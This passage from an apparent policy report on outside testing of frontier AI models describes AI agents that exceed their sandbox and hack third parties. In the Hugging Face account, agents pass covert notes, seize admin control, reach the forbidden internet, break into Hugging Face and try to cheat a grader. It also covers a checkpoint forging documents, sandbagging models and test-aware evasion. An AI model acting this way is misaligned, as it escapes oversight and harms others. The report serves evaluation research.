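This reasoning assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one the first team missed. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The table shows an invented case with the same totals as before.

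| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Insiders find | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Outsiders find | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Both find | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The formula gives the right answer for the easy flaws alone (16 × 10 / 8 = 20) and for the hard flaws alone (24 × 20 / 4 = 120). For the combined list it still gives 100, although there are 140 flaws, so 82 remain unfound rather than the estimated 42. Flaws that neither team can find make the error larger. If there were another 50 flaws that only a Yoruba speaker would notice, and neither team included a Yoruba speaker, the teams' counts would not change and the estimate would stay at 100.

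The estimate can also be too high. If the insiders test mostly biology and the outsiders mostly hacking, their lists will share very few flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that staff and outsiders reported significantly different kinds of browser flaws. In Chromium, 78.9% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases, the versions ordinary people use, compared with 50.1% of staff reports. A developer could reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of flaw, but the counts soon become too small to give reliable estimates. With 8 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimated total in the first example rises from 100 to 150.

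With AI models, it is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw. Two prompts that get past the same filter may exploit a single weakness or two different ones. Staff who lump findings together will see more overlap between testers and estimate fewer flaws.

### What a quiet internal round can tell the developer

When a developer's own staff find fewer and fewer new flaws, outside testers may still find more. The Good–Turing method will give a falling estimate of the chance that the next report reveals a new flaw, but that estimate applies only if the report comes from the same group using the same methods. If every tester reads only English, the estimate can approach zero even if a Bengali speaker would find a new flaw within an hour.

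Bug bounties show the same pattern. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on the platform HackerOne. The rate of new finds fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so finds in the 32nd week would be about a quarter of those in the first. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs, but the total grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, roughly as that number to the power of 1.10. Doubling the number of researchers was therefore associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs.

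Maillart and colleagues recommend bringing in new researchers, which makes sense if each person soon runs out of ideas. The link between the number of researchers and the number of bugs found does not prove that adding people causes the extra finds, since a programme with many easy bugs may attract more researchers. Still, a developer whose staff have stopped finding flaws can reasonably try different people before concluding that few flaws remain.

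Atefi and colleagues found a similar pattern in browsers. When a second person found the same flaw, it was often within days of the first report. Later rediscoveries were rare but continued for a long time. The researchers infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for years.

### Experts, crowds and automated testers

Automated testing competes with crowds because it can also make many attempts. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles run by Dreadnode, an AI security vendor. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some puzzles that called for creativity, however, users who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

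The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own method, and people who can write an attack program are likely to be more skilled to begin with. The researchers also classed sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three prompts could count as a failure of manual testing.

A crowd may also be less diverse than its size suggests, and a few persistent people may do most of the useful work. In these data, one user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total, and 41% of users never solved anything.

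All of the puzzles had a fixed solution that software could check. Gaikwad argues that automation is the right tool for searching a known list of harms but does not reveal when the list is incomplete. He therefore recommends measuring separately how thoroughly testers search the list and how quickly they add new kinds of harm to it. The distinction is useful, but his experiment did not test the claim that automation cannot extend the list, because it used translated requests from an existing benchmark. A current frontier model might well suggest some of the missing entries if asked.

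Gaikwad also cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African contributors with local knowledge and expertise in various fields. Its results showed that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Together with the uneven coverage at DEF CON, this suggests that a developer with a limited budget should recruit people with knowledge its team lacks before trying to attract large numbers. None of these studies compared experts with a crowd on the same model for the same number of hours, which would be the most direct test.

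Outsiders add to what a capable internal team finds, at least for browsers. They supplied 48% of the valid reports on Chromium and 30% of those on Firefox. But their reports did not always match the kinds of flaw that attackers exploited. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws were of critical severity, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. The exact percentages are uncertain because Atefi and colleagues identified only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium. They suggest larger bounties for the kinds of flaw that attackers use.

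### Duplicates, noise and late results

Reading reports from a large crowd takes a lot of work. About 15% of the valid reports on Chromium and 21% of those on Firefox were duplicates. Programmes typically don't pay for duplicates, so the second finder may not come back. But duplicates are still worth recording, because they show that different people can find the same flaw independently, and an attacker might find it too. Both estimates also depend on having duplicates.

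Judging submissions is also difficult. At DEF CON, graders rejected more than half of the submissions that participants believed were successful. In Anthropic's public challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. Gray Swan, which ran a public challenge on AI agents with $171,800 in prizes, used automated judging that AISI helped to calibrate, and AISI staff then reviewed appeals by hand. This division of labour is sensible because software can handle the volume while people concentrate on disputed cases.

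Timing is a more serious weakness of the late round. The full report on the 2023 DEF CON challenge appeared in 2024, when developers had probably already replaced some of the models. The organisers had also mixed research models with little safety training and products with several layers of protection, and the data did not identify the vendor. The report was useful for understanding language models in general, but a developer could not have used it to decide whether to release a particular model.

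Flaws that outsiders find in a finished product can also take longer to repair. In Chromium, repairs took an average of 81 days for flaws in stable releases and 12 days for those that affected only development versions. Firefox showed the opposite pattern, with 74 days for stable releases and 103 for development versions. In both browsers, though, more outsiders reported flaws in stable releases than in development versions (1,297 people compared with 198 for Chromium). Atefi and colleagues recommend paying bug hunters to spend more time on development versions. An AI developer could do the same by offering an invited bounty on an unreleased safeguard and leaving the open challenge until the system is nearly finished.

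## How early outsiders must arrive, and how long they need

An invitation-only bounty on an unreleased safeguard can start early and run for months. Most outside evaluators have much less control over their timetable, and complaints about timing often confuse the stage of development at which outsiders start with the number of working days they get. A team with three months on a finished model would miss different things than a team with two days on a half-trained one.

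### What a finished model can hide

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives two conditions that must both hold for a test of the final checkpoint to miss scheming. The model must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it does nothing visibly wrong while its developers have effective oversight. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for researchers to guess what it would do in other circumstances. If either condition fails, a careful tester can find evidence of scheming in the finished model.

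Earlier checkpoints help only if they reveal something that the final checkpoint conceals. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain, and nobody has yet confirmed a case of a model scheming in this way outside the laboratory.

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also stresses that a misaligned model can do harm before release. This argument applies even if the model hides nothing.

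Apollo published its post on 5 July 2026. Six days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack happened during internal tests of hacking ability, but the behaviour behind it began in training. In May and June 2026, OpenAI started training several research models it did not intend to release. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, many without internet access. However, they could reach an internal store of software packages, because some tasks required installing programs. They discovered they could leave notes for each other there.

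The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Training | One left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | No recorded response |
| About 26 May | Training | Used information from the notes to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
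| 26–27 June | Internal evaluation | Gained administrator control of the package store | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation and its message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Internal evaluation | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff rebuilt the store, closed the known holes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Internal evaluation | Built a new message board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice the break-in |
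| 19–21 July | Internal evaluation | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff followed up an alert, linked the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The first note appeared 60 days before the break-in, and an internal team saw part of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

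The evaluation was ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that uses hidden flags. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist then investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on one of the unreleased research models and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

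The agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading software worked so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. The investigators also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway.

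The investigation provides strong outside evidence of what happened in July, but explains much less about how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI set the period under review, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and fixes worked. The investigators also could not query the research model. The account of May and June therefore rests mostly on OpenAI's own reports.

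### Would an earlier outsider have caught it?

Apollo Research argues that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the incident. That seems clearly right for the main model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol did get outside tests, and Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. That finding gave OpenAI no warning of the attack, but it is compatible with it, since Apollo was looking for scheming and the agents were trying to cheat a grader.

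Whether an outsider present in May would have done better is conjecture, but there were signs to find. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. It found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe system settings had become more common as training went on, and so had serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents. An outsider who read the same records at the time might have noticed these increases.

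But OpenAI ran that search with monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Some of its staff did notice signs at the time, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the responders identified the source. The mistake was letting the run continue, and an outsider who saw the same alert might have made the same decision.

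An outsider would have had the best chance with regular access to such alerts and a way to raise concerns with senior managers. Apollo's post proposes a similar "process review", in which the developer records what it noticed during training and how it responded, then shares the log. Giving an evaluator only a checkpoint from May would probably have achieved little, because the behaviour depended on many agents sharing one piece of infrastructure, and a standard set of questions put to a single copy of the model would not have recreated that.

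### Results that go out of date

The main drawback of starting early is that the developer keeps changing the model. For example, Apollo tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The checkpoint schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malicious code, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

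Anthropic published Apollo's findings in the model's system card. It explained that the early checkpoint had been too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and that Anthropic had largely corrected this before release. Someone who read only Apollo's findings would therefore have misjudged the released model. The test was still useful because it described a serious fault while Anthropic could correct it. However, Anthropic said its staff had seen similar behaviour in early checkpoints, so Apollo may have confirmed the problem more than discovered it.

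Apollo, the outside evaluator, had tested the version that behaved badly, but the evidence that the released model behaved better came from Anthropic's own tests. A short repeat of Apollo's test on the final model would have been much more convincing evidence that the repair worked.

Early results can also be too reassuring. For instance, earlier checkpoints of GPT-6.2 Astra showed no sign of the loss of refusals that SecureBio later found.

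The obvious remedy is to run the same tests on more than one version. For GPT-5.5, Apollo compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier checkpoints and older models. Testing every checkpoint would be wasteful, so AISI has suggested testing at intervals, when there is reason to expect more risk, such as when a model in training first exceeds the previous best scores on general benchmarks or when a developer adds a significant tool to a released product.

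Apollo also points out that reviews of training can run alongside it, while every day spent reviewing a release candidate may delay the launch. But reviews during training still take up the time of the developer's researchers, who have to answer questions and prepare data when, in Apollo's impression, developers' alignment teams are already rushed.

### Four working days with GPT-6 Astra

The number of working days is a separate constraint, and it can be very tight. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but received only four, spread over six calendar days.

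The 20-day standard may be too generous, because SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum wrote it, and evaluators naturally prefer more time. But SecureBio had only four days, which would be short even if the standard were far too generous. SecureBio has promised to publish its access period for every assessment and to explain how any shortage of time is likely to affect its judgement of the risk. Without this information, a reader could easily mistake a test that was dropped for one that found no problems.

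Other disclosed periods vary widely. CNA gives the dates of the review of OpenAI's monitoring, and thezvi the planned length of Apollo's pilot.

| Evaluator and subject | Time | Details |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2–9 April 2026 | Two checkpoints |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days | 5 agreed; scope reduced |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October–13 November 2026 | Includes a repair and a retest |
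| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | 6 days on site | 2 planned at first |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July–11 August 2026 | One researcher from each |
| Apollo Research, pilot inside OpenAI | 4 months planned | Team of six |

Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. The actual testing time can be shorter, since an evaluator may spend some of those days arranging access or finding available staff. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get. These accounts may not be typical, because evaluators with a grievance may be more willing to talk to reporters, but SecureBio's dates also suggest short timelines.

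The number of days of access can also overstate how much testing an evaluator was able to do. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, according to Axios, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts. Suppose a set of tests needs 60,000 requests and the connection allows 1,000 an hour. An evaluator working alone could finish in 60 hours. If three evaluators each run the tests and share the connection equally, each needs 180 hours and would complete just over half of the tests in four days of continuous use.

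A developer can solve this problem quickly by raising the limit. OpenAI did so for the Hugging Face investigators, who estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days.

### Work that is hard to speed up

More computing power helps less when the work depends on people. Three SecureBio scientists, all with PhDs, spent about 22 hours in total questioning GPT-5.5 by hand. That fitted into a week because they already worked for SecureBio. An evaluator who needs an outside specialist has to find one, agree terms and wait until the specialist is available. Trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the model take even longer, especially in a laboratory, where the work has to wait for cells to grow.

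SecureBio also did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around GPT-5.5's refusals, and acknowledged that this left it uncertain about the safeguards. It did not attribute this gap to the timetable, but a serious search for jailbreaks can take far longer than a week, as Anthropic's two-month bounty showed.

Tests of long-running agents are hard to shorten for a different reason. In July the agents started their new message board on the evening of the 8th and found their first way into Hugging Face's systems early on the 11th. A test that ended after 24 hours would have recorded a lot of cheating but missed the attack on Hugging Face. Running more agents at once does not shorten the test much when each step depends on the one before.

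Someone then has to interpret the results. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also could not rule out that the model had misled them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. Using AI made the investigation possible in six days, but people still had to check a great deal of the analysis.

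The extra days clearly improved that investigation. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received a fuller set of 1,196, including some they had already seen. They say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. Since they also had new data and higher usage limits on the later visits, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time alone.

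A short test may reveal little if the model can tell it is being tested. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's account of its preliminary work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

Testers can't retest until a flaw has been repaired, and teams with little time may never get to it. Some checks happen only after release. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards after OpenAI had given the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio reports that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. The small number of early customers limited the danger, but by then the finding could only affect wider access.

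Short tests can still find large faults. SecureBio noticed GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals within five weekdays. An evaluator can also prepare before the final model exists. If it has run its tests on an earlier checkpoint, it will have fixed any broken tests and can spend the last week on whatever has changed. An early start can therefore partly make up for a short final period, even when the early results are obsolete.

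### Records that would settle the argument

Both sides currently argue from a handful of cases. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for bringing in outsiders during training, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals are evidence for a check just before release. Neither case shows how common its kind of flaw is.

Developers could provide much better evidence by publishing a short history of every serious flaw: when it first appeared, who noticed it and when, when staff fixed it, and who tested the repair. For the Hugging Face attack, such a history would begin with the note of 12 May and include the team that saw the messages two weeks later. With a few dozen histories, researchers could count how many flaws were visible during training, how many appeared only in the final weeks, and how many early findings no longer applied by release. If most serious flaws appeared late, it would be hard to justify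 sending many outsiders to test early checkpoints.

It is often hard to tell when a flaw first appeared, because a habit such as cheating can grow gradually over a training run. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. METR also thinks it would help to remove parts of the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes. That could identify a cause, but it would be expensive for a large model.

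These histories would also leave out flaws that nobody had found. A developer could get some idea of what outsiders miss by planting a known fault in a checkpoint and measuring how long they take to find it.

To help settle the dispute about working days, evaluators could simply record the day they made each important finding. AEF-1's 20 days would look excessive for most assessments if nearly all of these findings came in the first week, but if serious ones were still emerging in the third week, it would be unreasonable to give an evaluator only four days.

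## Whether deeper access changes what outsiders find

Even an evaluator with 20 working days can run only the tests that the developer's interface allows. Evaluators tend to ask for more access than they get, and several experiments since 2025 suggest how much more they would find with that access.

### The parts of access

A developer can grant at least seven kinds of access, most of them independently.

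| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling controls | See how probable each next word is, or write the start of a reply and let the model continue | How likely is a rare, harmful answer? |
| Versions without safeguards | Question a model that doesn't refuse, or switch off the filters around it | What could someone do with the model if its protections failed? |
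| Visible reasoning | Read what the model writes to itself before it answers | Did the model fail at a task, or choose not to do it? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Is a dangerous ability gone, or only suppressed? |
| Activations and weights | Inspect or alter the model's internal computations | Does the model treat a prompt as a test without saying so? |
| Training data | See what the model learned from | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
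| Internal documents and staff | Read the company's own results and ask how it got them | Do the company's findings agree with the evaluator's? |

Sampling controls can save a lot of work on rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If she can see the probability of each word, she can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. For example, three words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 give 1 in 10,000. This covers only that exact wording, so she still has to think of other ways the model might say the same thing.

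Versions without safeguards have already proved useful in practice, as when SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra's lost refusals.

### Three proposed levels

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill the gap.

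| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, checkpoints, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning | Outline of the training data and internal results; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities, other sampling controls and the classifiers' responses | Also the methods behind internal tests, and details of tools and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
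| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, custom training methods and direct access to the classifiers | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, when the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it includes much more than a customer gets and more than evaluators have often had. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to internal results can also be very limited. In one METR evaluation, OpenAI only confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

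Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today because existing technical and legal safeguards can address most of the risk. They expect AL3 to give the most accurate results, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model. Their confidence in AL3 therefore rests on experiments with open models, which support some kinds of deep access much better than others.

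### Recovering knowledge that a developer tried to remove

The clearest evidence concerns fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied 65 versions of a small open-weight Llama model from Meta. Each had undergone "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, here biology that someone could misuse. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal computations.

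The original model answered 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. An unlearning method called representation rerouting lowered the score to 26%, close to what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was nearly gone. A second method, ELM, lowered the score to 24%, but prompt attacks raised it to 38% and tampering attacks to 71%.

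Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples to recover the biology knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. This is very little material for learning biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the model. One unlearning method, TAR, resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Tester skill is unlikely to explain the gap, since the same researchers ran both kinds of attack on the same models. A better prompt attack, contributed privately by AISI, narrowed the gap slightly, but fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues also attacked nine models, most of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting.

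All of these models derived from the same small Llama model, so the size of the effect may differ for a frontier model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many tampering attacks and defences into one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison elsewhere.

What the result means for safety depends on who can tamper with the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can do what the researchers did, and the tampering score is a realistic estimate of the danger. If customers can only send prompts, the score is more like a cautious upper estimate. For ELM, a determined user could probably recover between the 38% that known prompts could and the 71% that tampering could. Che and colleagues also found that tampering results modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

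### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging, like unlearning, leaves a model with knowledge that it doesn't show. AISI organised a game to see whether testers could detect sandbagging, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes it. A red team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

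A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to the honest models.

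| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Its first report said that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The team thought Yew was almost certainly a sandbagger, but it was an ordinary weak model that the red team had padded with useless layers to make it look bigger. The team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the rules for winning, but the estimates still favored the wrong conclusions.

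Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution to a test question raised its scores sharply. But the team had already spent 160 hours with these models before it could train them, and no second team worked for 240 hours without fine-tuning for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the overall improvement came from deeper access. The team also ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

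Access to activations did not help much because the team did not trust what it saw. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and the team using the probes had no good way to tell false alarms from real ones. Taylor and colleagues think that team would have done somewhat better by relying more on the probes.

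Some of the difficulty was artificial because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to underperform strategically, without such direct training, might reveal this in its visible reasoning, although it might also resist fine-tuning better than a password-locked model. With only one blue team, the game can't give a reliable detection rate.

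Fine-tuning was better at recovering an ability than at proving that the model had hidden it. Training on one example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. This ambiguity hardly matters for many safety decisions, because a developer that needs to know how well a model can hack can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train on the tasks they are testing.

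### When simple methods did as well

A hidden aim is harder to look for than a hidden ability, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance what to measure. In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams with different access investigated a model it had trained to pursue a secret objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This shows that auditors can find a planted aim, but it is weak evidence that deeper access helps. The team that failed had the least access, which would happen one time in four if access made no difference and one team failed at random. The teams may also have differed in skill.

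AuditBench is a much larger follow-up that replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the same investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a larger Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

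With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, and a second AI model supplied a wide variety of these texts. The next two tools in the ranking were also black-box.

Tools that used the model's activations gave mixed results. On models with one relatively easy kind of training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool, designed to push the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

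Most of the gain to 58.0% came from using the same access better. When the agent had to come up with its own texts for the model to continue, it did no better than with chat, and it never used the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent had a similar problem with the white-box tools. One tool correctly showed that a model was processing the format of programming tests, but the agent failed to work out that the model was cheating on the tests.

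An experienced human researcher might have followed the clue, so AuditBench is weaker evidence against white-box access than the averages suggest. But the white-box tools came second even though planted behaviours often leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which should have given those tools an advantage.

An earlier experiment produced the same ranking. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets, such as a forbidden word or the user's gender. The best methods in every setting relied on prefilling, or writing the start of a reply (for example, "My secret is:") and letting the model finish it. White-box methods consistently helped, but less. For two of the three kinds of model, the researchers had mixed in ten times as much unrelated training data, because training on a narrow set of examples can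 make white-box tools look unrealistically good.

These results favor "black-box" methods only in a broad sense of the term, because a standard chat window doesn't let a user write the model's half of the conversation or leave the chat format. An evaluator would have to ask the developer for these sampling controls, but granting them takes far less trust than granting access to the weights.

### When the model recognises the test

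Evaluation awareness can undermine every method that relies on a model's replies. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions being tested, but that count is becoming less useful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes the passage and predicts that later models will continue this trend.

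Another forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, complains that Anthropic treated Apollo Research's lack of results on this model as a minor procedural detail. The complaint seems fair, because a lack of results shouldn't reassure anyone.

A model's activations may reveal awareness of being tested that its replies do not. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations within the pairs gave them a direction, and they scored other prompts by how far the model's activations lay along it. Given a real conversation and a test question, the best-placed probe in every model would rank the two correctly more than 70%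 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An AI judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty test. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark about testing.

The probe may detect the style of benchmark questions rather than a belief about being tested. However, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of several models towards the "test" side, the models talked more about being tested, so the probe's direction is at least somewhat related to awareness. A probe with 70% accuracy would not be reliable enough to clear a model on its own, but an evaluator could use it to decide which tests to distrust.

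An evaluator with access to activations can also try to remove a model's awareness of being tested and see what changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to add type hints, a kind of programming note, in tests but not in real use. When they pushed its activations towards real use, it added fewer hints. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. An evaluator who can only send prompts has no comparable way to check whether good behaviour depends on the model suspecting a test. But the effects of such interventions vary in size and sometimes direction between models, so an evaluator would first need to try them on a model whose behaviour she already knows.

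Making tests more realistic is an alternative that requires no access to the model's internals. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a close imitation of Claude Code by studying the requests the real product sends. On ordinary programming tasks, the models they tested could hardly tell records of the imitation from records of AISI's own work, and the best model was right 62% of the time.

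The imitation worked less well in the scenarios AISI used to check whether models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. These still seemed more like tests to the models than ordinary work did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Better software can't entirely solve this, because a request to alter a model's own successor looks like a test even in a realistic setting.

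Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. A model's reasoning is often the easiest place to see whether it did a task badly by mistake or on purpose, so the result for GPT-5 is somewhat less reassuring.

The developer's records of real use can also help. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), traditional alignment tests produced signs of test awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real use did, while the rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those of real use. Simulation looks very promising, but an outsider could not check this comparison without figures from the company's real traffic.

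### What developers risk, and how to limit it

Developers have good reason to worry about the risks of deeper access. If an evaluator keeps a copy of the weights, a thief has one more place to steal them from. Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of prompts that defeat the filters.

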